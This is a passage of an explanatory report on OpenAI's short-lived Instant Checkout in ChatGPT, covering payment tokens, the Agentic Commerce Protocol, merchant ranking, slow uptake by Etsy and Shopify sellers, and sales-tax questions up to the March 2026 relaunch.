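# OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout and the relaunch of ChatGPT shopping in March 2026

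## Background: how an online purchase works and what OpenAI changed

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI relaunched shopping in ChatGPT and moved away from selling goods inside the chat. Six months earlier it had introduced Instant Checkout, which let users in the United States pay a merchant without leaving the conversation. OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not given merchants enough flexibility, and that merchants could now use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products. The relaunch added visual browsing, side-by-side comparisons and more up-to-date product information. Shoppers now generally pay in the merchant's app or on its website.

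Payment is only one step in an online order, and much of the other work is invisible to the shopper. For example, a shopper might buy a $40 desk lamp from a small shop whose website runs on Shopify's online-store software.

### A $40 lamp, from search to return

The shopper first has to find the lamp. To show it, a search engine or chatbot needs data about it, which can come from the shop's web pages or from a product feed, a structured file or data stream in which a merchant lists products, prices and stock. According to *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's documentation for merchants, a feed covers titles, descriptions, images, prices and availability. OpenAI recommends that merchants upload the whole feed once a day and send changes in between. The brass lamp and the black lamp each get their own entry, since one can sell out while the other stays in stock. If the black lamp sells out at noon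 and the shop last sent its feed at midnight, the shopper may still see it listed as in stock that afternoon.

OpenAI warns on its help page for shoppers, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, that ChatGPT's first answer typically shows the price from the first merchant on its list, which may not be the lowest. OpenAI also tells shoppers to confirm the final price, stock and return policy with the merchant before buying.

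Once the lamp is in the cart, the merchant sets the total, usually using Shopify's software to calculate it. The total is more than the lamp's $40 price because it includes shipping and sales tax, which depend on where the lamp is going. In the examples OpenAI published for Instant Checkout, an order without an address has no delivery options and cannot go through. When the shopper adds an address in San Francisco, the merchant's system returns the tax and the prices of standard and express shipping. If shipping is $5 and tax is $3.20, the shopper owes $48.20.

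The next step is the card payment, which involves the customer, the bank that issued the card, a card network such as Visa, the merchant and the merchant's bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024). Merchants rarely deal with all of these directly. They hire a payment processor, such as Stripe, which moves the money from the customer's card or account to the merchant. The service's *How the Credit Card Competition Act of 2023 Could Affect Consumers* explains that on a website, a payment gateway captures the card details and passes them on.

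A card payment has two stages, and the money moves in the second, after the shopper has clicked. *How CAS Works*, the U.S. Treasury's guide to the card service it runs for federal agencies, describes both. In authorization, the merchant sends a request through the processor and the network to the issuing bank, which sends back an approval or a refusal. In clearing and settlement, the parties reconcile the transaction and the money reaches the merchant's account.

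During those few seconds of authorization, the issuing bank, processors and merchants also judge whether the person using the card is its owner. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* lists the risk scores that a seller may receive with a payment passed along by an AI system. Among other things, the scores estimate whether the card is stolen, whether someone is testing card numbers, and whether a bot is using the card. Merchants have reason to check, because if the card's real owner disputes the charge, the bank can reverse the payment (a chargeback), and the lamp may already have been delivered.

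Passing a card number between companies is risky, so payment firms use payment tokens, which are codes that stand in for the number. Stripe lets the company that issues a token restrict it to one seller, cap the amount and set an expiry time. The seller can see the card's brand and last four digits, but not the full number. For the lamp, the token would be good for $48.20 only at this shop, so a thief who copied it could not use it to buy a $400 chair at another shop.

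The shop packs the lamp and hands it to a carrier. If it arrives broken, the shopper turns to the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for payment, refunds and support. Most brands fill this role without knowing the term, according to Shopify's guide. The name on the card statement is a good clue to who the merchant of record is. Stripe's *Merchant of record vs. seller of record* gives the example of Amazon, which is the merchant of record for some sales by outside vendors and appears on those buyers' statements. A company can handle the payment without being responsible for the sale. When a payment company signs up small businesses under its own account, those businesses remain legally responsible for the sale, its taxes and any disputes, according to Stripe's *Merchant of record vs. payment facilitator*.

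Customer data ends up in several places. The shop has the buyer's name, address and order history in its Shopify account, and can use them to handle a return or suggest a matching floor lamp. The processor and the banks have the payment records. Processors may also want to use those records for their own purposes, and *The Merchant of Record (MoR) Designation*, by the law firm Taft, advises merchants to consider restricting this by contract. If the search began in ChatGPT, OpenAI also has the conversation, in which the shopper may have mentioned reasons for choosing the lamp, such as a budget, a new apartment or a dislike of brass. When OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature called shopping research in November 2025, it promised that it never shares chats with retailers.

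Retailers care where the checkout happens partly because a shopper on the store's own site can log in, collect loyalty points and add another item, such as a light bulb, to the order. On the day of the relaunch, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) described Walmart and Gap as divided over who should control checkout.

Merchants judge the outcome by the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy. The rate depends on which shoppers are counted. Suppose ChatGPT shows the lamp to 10,000 people, 1,000 of them click through to the shop, and 20 buy it. The conversion rate is 2% of the people who clicked through, but 0.2% of the people who were shown the lamp. Two companies' rates are therefore comparable only if both count shoppers from the same stage.

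### Referring, hosting the payment, or acting as agent

A chatbot can take part in the lamp sale to different degrees. It can refer the shopper by recommending the lamp and linking to the shop, where the shopper does everything else. It can host the payment by showing a "Buy" button in the chat. The chatbot's operator then collects the address and card details, and the merchant's systems receive the order and charge the card. Or it can act as the shopper's agent and complete the purchase on the shop's own website once the shopper has approved it.

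Before September 2025, ChatGPT's dedicated shopping features only referred shoppers. OpenAI began hosting payments on September 29, 2025, with the launch announced in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), and returned mainly to referrals after March 2026. Since November 13, 2026, it has also supported the agent role through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature made for that role. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI's "dots" agents can pay with a token after the user approves the purchase. For now, the wallet is open only to US adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, and other users still get referrals.

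OpenAI's terms blur these roles a little. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI already called ChatGPT "the user's AI agent" because it passed information between the user and the merchant. But the user still tapped "Buy" and confirmed the shipping and payment details, so "hosting" describes ChatGPT's role better.

The practical difference for the lamp shop is what it has to build. OpenAI's documentation for Instant Checkout required a merchant's systems to let ChatGPT create, change, complete, cancel and look up orders, though a platform such as Shopify could do much of that work for its merchants. With the wallet, OpenAI wants businesses to be able to accept payments using the systems they already have (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). For this to work, websites must let the agent in, and fraud checks built to stop bots must allow some of them through.

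Hosting the checkout also changed where the buyer's card details were stored. Stripe's *Build your checkout flow for agentic commerce* describes an arrangement in which the operator of the AI system stores these details and has a token issued for each purchase. The shop then uses the token to charge the card. OpenAI did not become the merchant of record, and the shop's name still appeared on the card statement.

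The March 2026 relaunch did not completely end checkout inside ChatGPT. TechInformed found afterward that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. On the day of the relaunch, Walmart also opened its own service inside ChatGPT, which included Walmart's payment system.

### ChatGPT shopping before Instant Checkout

OpenAI first gave ChatGPT dedicated shopping features on April 28, 2025. Users could ask for a product such as an office chair, look through recommendations and follow a link to buy it on a merchant's website. The features were available to everyone, including people without an account, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT goes after Google in online shopping* (2025). They initially covered fashion, beauty, home goods and electronics. The results were not ads, and OpenAI took no commission on sales, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds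 shopping features to ChatGPT Search*.

Merchants had little control over how the early version listed their products. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*, a digest of OpenAI's documentation from that spring, explains that ChatGPT picked products using the shopper's question, anything it had saved about the shopper's tastes, and product data from outside providers. If a shopper named a budget, ChatGPT gave more weight to price. But OpenAI accepted no product feeds from merchants, and the order in which merchants appeared came mostly from the outside providers. ChatGPT did not reorder them by price, shipping or return policy, so a shop selling the lamp for $40 could appear below one charging $46. If a shop's listing showed an old price, the shop could not send OpenAI a corrected feed.

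OpenAI has since changed both. By November 2026 merchants could apply to send feeds directly, and OpenAI listed price, availability and quality among the factors it used to rank merchants.

OpenAI made no money from referring shoppers for free. When Instant Checkout launched, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing, and the company was burning through many billions of dollars a year, according to *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025). Every free conversation uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. Many users were still not paying a year later. *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026) put the number of paying users at nearly 100 million at the end of September 2026, about one-twelfth of the 1.2 billion weekly users in November.

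Shopping offered OpenAI a way to earn money from users without charging them. According to *ChatGPT search now offers you products and brands* (Gülen, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already open in April 2025 to "tasteful" affiliate fees, which are commissions for sending a buyer to a shop, but not to selling places in the results. With Instant Checkout, OpenAI chose to charge merchants a fee on each completed purchase. Such a fee is easier to collect for a company that hosts the checkout, because it can see each order go through. A company that only refers shoppers has to rely on tracking links or the merchant's records to learn whether they bought anything.

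A sales fee earns OpenAI nothing when people only browse. In the lamp example, 10,000 people saw the product and 20 bought it, for $800 in sales before tax and shipping. Each percentage point of fee would bring OpenAI $8. To earn substantial revenue this way, OpenAI needed large numbers of participating shops and of users willing to press "Buy" in a chat window.

### Timeline

Digital Commerce 360 (2025) and Forrester, a market research firm, recorded most of the events between the 2025 launch and the 2026 relaunch.

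- **April 28, 2025:** ChatGPT begins showing products with links to merchants' websites.
- **September 29, 2025:** OpenAI launches Instant Checkout with US sellers on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade and vintage goods.
- **October 2025:** Walmart and OpenAI announce a partnership for purchases in ChatGPT.
- **November 2025:** Target announces its own partnership, and OpenAI adds shopping research.
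- **January 11, 2026:** Google announces a rival standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, with Shopify, Etsy, Walmart, Target and Wayfair.
- **March 4, 2026:** News breaks that OpenAI is shutting down Instant Checkout.
- **March 18, 2026:** Walmart announces that it will put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT.
- **March 24, 2026:** OpenAI relaunches ChatGPT shopping around finding and comparing products.
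- **November 13, 2026:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for Pro subscribers in the US.

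## How Instant Checkout worked at its launch in September 2025

Instant Checkout launched on September 29, 2025, for US users of ChatGPT's free, Plus and Pro versions. They could buy only from US sellers on Etsy, one item at a time. Over a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, Skims, Spanx and Vuori, were "coming soon." OpenAI also planned to add carts with several items and expand to more merchants and regions. Its announcement gave no dates for these plans, but eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that countries outside the US would have to wait until 2026.

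Shopify made the same promise to its merchants in a September 2025 post, saying they would sell inside ChatGPT with "no links or redirects, just seamless commerce" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI was also working with several other large retailers, which Michelle Fradin, ChatGPT's product lead, declined to name.

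On Etsy, Instant Checkout included only sellers in Offsite Ads, a program through which Etsy advertises their products elsewhere, an Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail (2025). Etsy enrolls all sellers automatically, and some can opt out. Buyers had to log in to ChatGPT, according to *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, a help page from Link, Stripe's digital wallet. ChatGPT's earlier shopping features had worked without an account.

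On the same day, OpenAI and Stripe released the technology behind the feature as the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that any company, including OpenAI's competitors, could use to exchange product, order and payment data between AI systems and merchants. Fradin told Goldman that merchants would have less work to do for each new platform. "Agentic commerce" means shopping in which an AI system does some of the finding, choosing or paying for a person. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* argued that the label was premature because a human still had to find the product and click to buy it.

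### One Etsy order, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT for gifts for a ceramics lover, one of OpenAI's examples, and likes a $32 handmade bowl from an Etsy seller. The steps below follow the first version of the protocol, but the prices are invented. Simply Business reported that an order from ChatGPT looked to the seller like any other Etsy sale, so Etsy's systems presumably handled the merchant's steps.

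The merchant's systems store the order as a checkout session, a record they update until the shopper pays or gives up. ChatGPT works on this record by sending requests, known as calls. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* defines four main calls and a fifth that retrieves the session's current state.

| Call | When ChatGPT sends it | What the merchant's systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The shopper starts to buy | Open a session and return the price |
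| Update | The shopper changes the item, address or shipping | Recalculate and return the whole order |
| Complete | The shopper confirms the payment | Charge the card and create the order |
| Cancel | The shopper backs out before paying | Close the session |

The create call needs only the bowl's identifier and a quantity of one. The merchant's systems look up the rest and reply with the item, its price, any error messages and links to documents such as the shop's terms. This reply is "authoritative," meaning it overrides whatever ChatGPT showed earlier. If ChatGPT listed the bowl at $30 from an old product feed, the shopper now sees the merchant's current price of $32.

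The shopper then enters an address, and ChatGPT sends an update. The merchant's reply, much simplified and with amounts in cents, might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "checkout_session_123",
  "status": "ready_for_payment",
  "items": [{ "id": "blue_bowl", "quantity": 1 }],
  "shipping_options": [
    { "id": "standard", "total": 600 },
    { "id": "express", "total": 1400 }
  ],
  "selected_shipping": "standard",
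  "totals": { "item": 3200, "shipping": 600, "tax": 276, "total": 4076 }
}
```

The shopper owes $40.76. Choosing express shipping triggers another update, and the merchant's systems return a new total of $48.76. ChatGPT doesn't calculate any of these amounts. The merchant can also send messages that depend on the address, such as the chemical warnings California requires on some products.

If the shopper kept standard shipping, they then confirmed the order and chose how to pay. ChatGPT subscribers could use the card they already had on file, and other choices included a new card or Link. ChatGPT obtained a payment token and included it in the complete call. The merchant could still refuse the order. If a handmade bowl was the only one of its kind and another buyer had just bought it, the merchant's systems returned an "out of stock" error. Otherwise they charged $40.76, created the order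 and returned a link where the buyer could track it.

If the connection drops at this moment, ChatGPT might not receive confirmation that the order went through. The protocol therefore attaches a unique key to each request. If ChatGPT repeats the "complete" call with the same key, the merchant's systems must return the first result, so the buyer does not pay for two bowls. OpenAI required merchants to demonstrate this, along with their handling of sold-out items and declined cards, before they went live.

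After the sale, the merchant sends ChatGPT updates, such as when the bowl ships. The cancel call works only on an unfinished checkout, so a buyer who changes their mind after the sale has to ask the merchant to cancel.

### Shared Payment Tokens and other processors

The token in the complete call usually came from Stripe, which called its version the Shared Payment Token. Once the buyer confirms the bowl, OpenAI requests a token from Stripe. The request, as shown in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, specifies the saved payment method and the limits on the token's use. For the bowl, the maximum amount would be $40.76. If the merchant later noticed it had undercharged for shipping by $5, it could not use the token to collect the difference.

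When the merchant uses the token, Stripe copies the payment method into the merchant's account, without the full card number. The copy includes the billing details but not the buyer's previous addresses or the result of any earlier check of the card's security code. From then on, refunds and financial reports work as if the buyer had given the card to the merchant directly. OpenAI can revoke a token that the merchant has not used, and Stripe notifies both companies when a token is used or revoked.

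Merchants that used a payment processor other than Stripe had two options. They could accept a Shared Payment Token and have their own processor handle the payment, and Stripe would still supply its fraud scores. Or they could follow the protocol's Delegated Payment Spec, under which their processor issues the token.

In a delegated payment, OpenAI sends the card details directly to the merchant's payment processor, along with limits on their use. In an example from Worldpay, a payment processor, the merchant may charge the card once, for up to $20, before a set time. The processor stores the details and returns a token to OpenAI, which passes it to the merchant in the complete call. The merchant sends the token to the processor, which looks up the card and charges it, so the card number doesn't pass through the merchant's systems. Large merchants that met the card industry's strictest security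 requirements and had their own secure card storage could receive the details themselves.

This second option was less developed than the first. OpenAI described Stripe's token as the first compatible implementation and said more processors were "coming soon." The version Worldpay documented accepts only guest card payments. It does not support 3-D Secure, an extra check in which the buyer's bank may ask for a code from the buyer's phone. A merchant that relied on this check for expensive orders would have had to do without it.

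OpenAI advertised that merchants already using Stripe could enable payments with "as little as one line of code." Retailers that did not sell through a platform such as Etsy or Shopify also had to supply a product feed, respond to checkout requests and send order updates themselves.

### What each party saw, and who bore the losses

OpenAI promised to share only the information the merchant needed for the order. The division of data looked roughly like this:

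| Party | What it received |
|---|---|
| Buyer | The merchant's name, the itemized total, shipping options and order updates |
| OpenAI | The conversation, the buyer's address and payment method, the total and the order's status |
| Merchant | The buyer's name, email and shipping address, the items, a token and limited card details |
| Payment processor | The payment details, the amount and the seller |

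The merchant could also receive the buyer's phone number and the fraud scores. The protocol had no field for the conversation, so the potter would not learn that the bowl was a gift for a sister who collects blue ceramics. Modern Retail found sellers who worried about losing such details and about shoppers overlooking information about the sellers' businesses.

Merchants remained responsible for refunds and disputes, according to OpenAI's documentation. If an item arrived cracked, the seller decided whether to give a refund, paid it if so, and sent ChatGPT an update to correct the order's status. Link told customers who had paid through its wallet to contact the store for help.

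The same rule covered stolen cards. If a thief bought the bowl and the card's owner disputed the charge, the merchant faced the chargeback, even though OpenAI had collected the card details. A shop can watch its own website for warning signs, such as a visitor trying several cards in a row. In a sale through ChatGPT, it had to rely more on the fraud scores that came with the payment, and it could refuse the order if they looked bad.

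OpenAI warns on its help page that ChatGPT may generate simplified product titles and descriptions, so a buyer can also complain about text the merchant did not write. If a simplified description left out that a bowl was not dishwasher-safe, the buyer would still return it to the seller.

### The ranking promise

OpenAI said at the launch that ChatGPT ranked products "purely on relevance to the user," that items with Instant Checkout were "not preferred in product results," and that the fee merchants paid on each purchase did not influence the results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider availability, price, quality, whether a merchant was the primary seller, and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled."

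Both statements can be true because ChatGPT selects products and ranks stores in separate steps. If a shopper asks for a steel water bottle, ChatGPT first selects which bottles to show, and Instant Checkout should not affect that selection. If the shopper picks a bottle that three stores sell, ChatGPT then ranks the stores, and offering Instant Checkout could move a store up the list. OpenAI's stated reason for this was "to optimize the user experience," and paying in the chat does save the shopper a few steps.

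The second choice can decide which store gets the sale of the water bottle, though it hardly matters for the handmade bowl, which only one seller has. Suppose one store charges $25 for the bottle and requires a visit to its website, while another charges $28 and offers Instant Checkout. OpenAI would earn a fee only from the second. It published no weights for its ranking factors, so merchants could not tell whether Instant Checkout only broke ties or could make up for a $3 higher price. Fradin told Goldman that there was no fixed formula for merchants to optimize against. Without one, the ranking is harder to game, but outsiders also have more trouble checking the promise.

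The two choices were also less separate than OpenAI's wording suggested. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT's first answer usually shows the price from the first merchant on its list. If it worked the same way in 2025, putting the $28 store first would have made the bottle look more expensive next to competing bottles, so the order of the merchants could have affected which product the shopper chose.

Product feeds also linked Instant Checkout to ranking. Merchants had to supply a feed to join, and OpenAI told them that adding optional information such as reviews and richer images improved their ranking. Fradin said that some brands were sending more detail than they published on their own websites. A merchant who joined could therefore rank higher because of its better data, even if the "Buy" button itself had no effect on ranking. That advantage seems fair if the data helps the shopper.

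OpenAI's rules left these possibilities open, but that does not prove that ChatGPT favored paying merchants. Search Engine Land reported that outside data providers mostly determined the order of merchants in the spring of 2025. With Instant Checkout, OpenAI added its own payment feature to the ranking factors. OpenAI's help page for shoppers no longer lists the feature as a factor.

### What the first version lacked

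The most visible limitation was the lack of a multi-item cart. A shopper could not add a second bowl in another color, or a set of spoons from the same shop, and pay for everything together. The limit was in what OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, because the protocol could already describe such an order. An example order in Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* contains three units of one product and one of another. The limit ruled out a common way for merchants to raise the value of an order, and Search Engine Land noted that OpenAI had yet to define how they could suggest additional or more expensive items.

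Even with a cart, a shopper sending bowls to two friends would have needed two orders, because each session allowed only one delivery address and one shipping choice. Buying from several independent stores would also have required a separate session and payment token for each store.

Merchants could show sale prices in Instant Checkout, but OpenAI provided no field for buyers to enter a discount code. The protocol's overview mentioned shoppers changing "discounts" during checkout, but the update call accepted only buyer details, items, an address and a shipping choice. Shoppers who had a code from a store had to buy on the store's website to use it.

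The protocol did not support loyalty accounts either. The buyer's details were a name, an email address and an optional phone number. A store might have matched the email address to a member's account on its own, but the shopper could not log in to that account or spend points during checkout. If a purchase required signing in, the merchant's systems could return an error to ChatGPT indicating this, but the shopper could not sign in there.

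Instant Checkout could not offer store pickup because the protocol supported only shipping and digital delivery. This mattered little to most Etsy sellers, but more to a chain with hundreds of stores, whose customers may want to order in the morning and collect after work.

Personalized goods were a problem for Etsy. The protocol identified each item only by a code and a quantity, so an order had no space for a name to engrave on a bowl. Unless Etsy found a way around this, buyers who wanted an inscription had to order on Etsy's website.

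The Agentic Commerce Protocol website listed subscriptions among the purchases that merchants could set up, but the first delegated payment rules limited each token to a single purchase. A coffee roaster, for example, could not use one token to charge a customer every month. Later versions of the protocol added some of the missing features, including discounts.

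## Etsy and Shopify sellers: few stores and few sales

### Etsy: plenty of goods, few buyers

When Instant Checkout launched, Etsy said that shoppers could buy millions of its sellers' items in ChatGPT. More than five months later, an Etsy spokesperson said that the feature had not produced a large volume of sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). The spokesperson was not surprised, because many people were still new to shopping in ChatGPT.

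Etsy did not disclose the number of orders. A marketplace of its size might describe a volume as small even if it would be large for a single seller, so the statement rules out a big success but gives little other indication of how many people bought.

Instant Checkout covered only some of the Etsy products that ChatGPT showed. In early October 2025, Modern Retail gave ChatGPT requests such as "Buy Etsy flower vase" and "Buy Etsy dog mug." Dozens of Etsy products came up each time, but many had only a "visit" button that led to Etsy's website. Only products from sellers in Etsy's Offsite Ads program were eligible for Instant Checkout, and Etsy declined to say how many sellers that was. Some shoppers must have chosen products they could not buy in the chat. But millions of other items were available, so a shortage of goods is a poor explanation for the low sales.

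Etsy was happier with the visitors ChatGPT sent to its website. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said traffic from AI services was roughly 15 times higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, though still under 1% of all visits, Digital Commerce 360 reported. The share was still a fraction of a percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Etsy Bets on AI to Attract the Shoppers It’s Been Losing*, and Etsy described these visitors as keen to buy.

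These percentages don't measure Instant Checkout, because someone who bought a bowl inside ChatGPT never visited Etsy's website, and Etsy also worked with Google and Microsoft on AI shopping. But they help explain why Etsy could be disappointed with the checkout but pleased with ChatGPT. Many more people were clicking through from AI services than a year before, while few were paying in the chat.

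There is also evidence that ChatGPT's users were often not ready to buy anywhere. Modern Retail (2025) covered an academic paper that found low sales from shoppers whom ChatGPT had referred to stores' websites. Those shoppers used the store's normal checkout, so an unfamiliar payment screen in a chatbot could not have put them off. The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. It covered a short period in which ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2% of the traffic, and it counted only the last click before a purchase. If a shopper asked ChatGPT about vases on Monday and bought one on Thursday by typing in the store's address, the sale was not credited to ChatGPT.

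Etsy had little information of its own to settle the matter. Its spokesperson said that Instant Checkout mainly let the company see completed transactions, according to *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026), which drew on reporting by CNBC. Etsy could see much less of what happened before a sale than it can on its own website, where it can see, for example, that people look at a bowl and leave when they learn the shipping cost.

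### Shopify: a million merchants promised, about a dozen live

Few Shopify stores had joined Instant Checkout by early 2026. OpenAI had said in September 2025 that over a million Shopify merchants were coming soon. The two available counts of how many had joined both came from Shopify.

The better-known count comes from Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, who said at a Morgan Stanley investor conference in San Francisco on March 3, 2026, that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools. His count included Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, so the number selling through ChatGPT alone could have been lower.

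Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, published in March, gave a higher count of Shopify merchants live in ChatGPT, "closer to 30 and climbing." That count is also older, since Shopify had given it to Forrester about a month earlier, around early February.

These numbers conflict. If about 30 merchants were selling through ChatGPT in February and the number was rising, there should have been more than a dozen across three AI services in March. Finkelstein may have been giving a rough figure, or describing only the first group to join. Quartr's *Shopify (SHOP) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026) presents the dozen as "initial adoption." Some merchants may also have dropped out. The difference hardly matters for judging Instant Checkout, since even 30 merchants out of a million is only 0.003%.

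Finkelstein blamed the AI companies for the delay. "We're just waiting for the agent applications to continue to open the doors," he said, according to TechRound. He predicted that thousands more merchants would be live within a couple of weeks, and millions within a year or two. News of OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout broke the next day, before his prediction could be tested.

Quartr reports that Shopify merchants' sales originating in AI tools grew 15-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. The figure appears to be an estimate, and Quartr does not give the starting amount. Few stores could take an order inside a chatbot, so nearly all of that growth must have come from shoppers who clicked through and paid on the store's own website. Shopify's merchants had less reason to hurry to adopt the new checkout because they were already getting customers from AI services without it.

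### Why stores joined slowly

Merchants had to apply to use Instant Checkout, and OpenAI had to bring each active retailer in individually, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, which relayed reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. That process is manageable for 30 stores, but even if OpenAI had added 100 merchants every day, it would have needed 27 years to reach a million.

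OpenAI's approval process is more likely than the technical work to have held up Shopify's merchants, because Shopify could build most of the connection once and use it for all its stores. Finkelstein had a reason to blame someone else, but The Information's report that retailers joined one at a time supports his account.

Some retailers were in no hurry to join. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that to be "ready for prime time," Instant Checkout would need features including live stock tracking, coupons, customer data, store pickup and a connection to the retailer's loyalty program. OpenAI never delivered all of them. A store that depended on any of these features had good reason to wait, even if OpenAI would have approved it immediately.

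Stores describe similar products in different ways. One shop lists a sweater as "navy, size M," another lists it as "midnight, 10–12," and a third shows the color only in the photo. A person can work out that all three sell a medium blue sweater, but software can compare them reliably only if every version of every product has its color, size and price in the same fields and format.

Leigh McKenzie, a director at the marketing software company Semrush, called doing this in real time for tens of millions of products a "decade-scale problem." McKenzie told Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns, that Google had already solved it with Merchant Center, its service for merchants' product listings (*OpenAI's big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*). The payment company Adyen reached a similar view from work with more than 200 large merchants. TechRound reported that Adyen named five obstacles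 to AI shopping: product data not designed for machines, competing protocols, old retail software, unsettled questions of trust and liability, and the work of bringing in merchants at scale.

Messy product data should have been a smaller problem for Shopify's merchants than for most. They already entered their products in Shopify's software, and the company's database, Shopify Catalog, supplied them to AI services in a standard format. So although messy data can explain why a chain with 20-year-old software was slow to join, it is a weaker explanation for why so few Shopify stores did.

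**Old prices and stock.** Prices and stock keep changing, so standardizing the data once is not enough. The merchant's systems caught outdated data before payment, but only after the shopper had decided to buy. A shop's own website would have grayed out a sold-out medium sweater from the start, and might have shown a green one that was still available next to it.

Frank Landymore explained in *OpenAI’s Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster*, written for Futurism, that data that is only slightly wrong or out of date can cause a transaction to fail. A wrong price is less serious, but a shopper who sees a sweater's price rise from $60 to $68 may well give up.

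Outdated product data matters less when ChatGPT only refers shoppers to a store. If a sweater has sold out, the shopper sees that on the shop's page and can look at its other items. Keeping data current was also a problem for OpenAI's competitors. In March 2026, Google updated its shopping agent tools to use real-time product data, partly to reduce pricing mistakes and offers of sold-out goods, according to Mishra.

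**Products meant for other channels.** Retailers sell some products only through certain channels. A clothing brand might make 200 jackets to sell only on its own website, where it hopes buyers will also join its mailing list. If ChatGPT takes its data from that website, or from a feed that lists everything on it, the jackets appear in the chat too. Forrester found that ChatGPT and similar services had shown exclusive products that retailers never intended to sell there, and called inventory management "disastrously absent from the plan."

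Forrester proposed that retailers choose which products to sell through AI services and set stock aside for them. The clothing brand could keep the exclusive jacket off these services and reserve 50 of its ordinary ones. Brands that supply department stores do this routinely. But it takes staff time, and jackets reserved for a channel with almost no sales may sit unsold while the website runs out.

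Low sales and slow progress probably reinforced each other. Landymore argued that OpenAI had little incentive to take on the hard work of running a storefront because few people finished a purchase in the chat. Slow progress could also have held down sales, since shoppers who rarely see a "Buy" button don't get used to pressing it. Etsy's experience suggests that more stores alone would not have fixed this, but handmade goods are an unusual test. People may want to look closely at a one-off vase and read about its maker, which they don't need to do with a pack of batteries. Walmart's test with 200,000 products is better evidence on ordinary goods.

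### The sales tax question

As of February 2026, OpenAI also had not built a way to collect state sales taxes and pay them to the states, according to The Decoder, which was again citing The Information. The Keyword contrasted this with Amazon, Shopify and eBay, which calculate tax automatically at checkout.

OpenAI may have needed such a system even though the merchant calculated the tax, charged the card and was the merchant of record. States have their own rules about who must collect their taxes, and those rules can require a company other than the merchant of record to do it.

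In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that a state can require sellers to collect its sales tax even if they have no premises there. Because pursuing thousands of small sellers is a lot of work, every state with a general sales tax has passed a law that makes large online marketplaces, usually called "marketplace facilitators" in these laws, collect the tax for their sellers. Etsy is one, so when a potter sells a bowl there, Etsy collects the tax and sends it to the state.

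Whether ChatGPT was a marketplace in this sense depends on the state. New York's law applies only if a company both provides the place where the sale happens and collects the customer's payment, either itself or through a company it hires. ChatGPT arguably provided the place, but the merchant's own processor took the payment, so OpenAI had a good argument that the law did not apply.

California's definition is broader and comes close to describing Instant Checkout. It can include a company that earns money from sellers, passes offers or acceptances between them and buyers, and lists their products or takes orders, even if it never handles the payment.

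The difference could cost OpenAI money. Suppose an Ohio shop sells about $3,000 worth of blankets a year to customers in California. Out-of-state shops generally have to collect California's tax only once their sales there exceed $500,000 a year, so this shop adds none on its own website. If OpenAI were the marketplace facilitator for a $50 blanket, California would treat OpenAI as the retailer, and OpenAI would have to collect the tax regardless of the $500,000 threshold because its headquarters are in San Francisco. At a rate of 8.6%, the tax would be $4.30. If OpenAI failed to collect it, the state could demand the money from OpenAI, which would have earned only $2 from the sale at the 4% fee it charged Shopify merchants.

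Collecting the tax would have been awkward too, because in Instant Checkout the shop set the total and received all the money. OpenAI would have needed to add the $4.30 to the shop's total and then collect it from the shop. It would also have had to avoid adding tax again when a larger shop had already collected it.

Orders from Etsy were simpler because Etsy already handled the tax. This may partly explain why Etsy's sellers were live on the first day while independent Shopify stores waited. But Etsy also needed only one connection and one approval for all its sellers, which would explain the difference even if tax had not been a problem.

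It is uncertain how much tax contributed to the delay. The claim that OpenAI had no tax system comes from The Information, which also reported that OpenAI was unprepared for privacy and payment rules, according to Morton in *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*. When OpenAI explained its change of plan to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), it spoke of meeting "merchants and users where they are" and did not mention tax. These accounts do not name any state that had told OpenAI to collect tax, or report whether OpenAI thought it had to. The idea that marketplace laws held back the Shopify rollout is an inference from how those laws work, but it is plausible, because OpenAI would have had little reason to build a tax system if it was certain that merchants would always be responsible.

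## Walmart's test with 200,000 products

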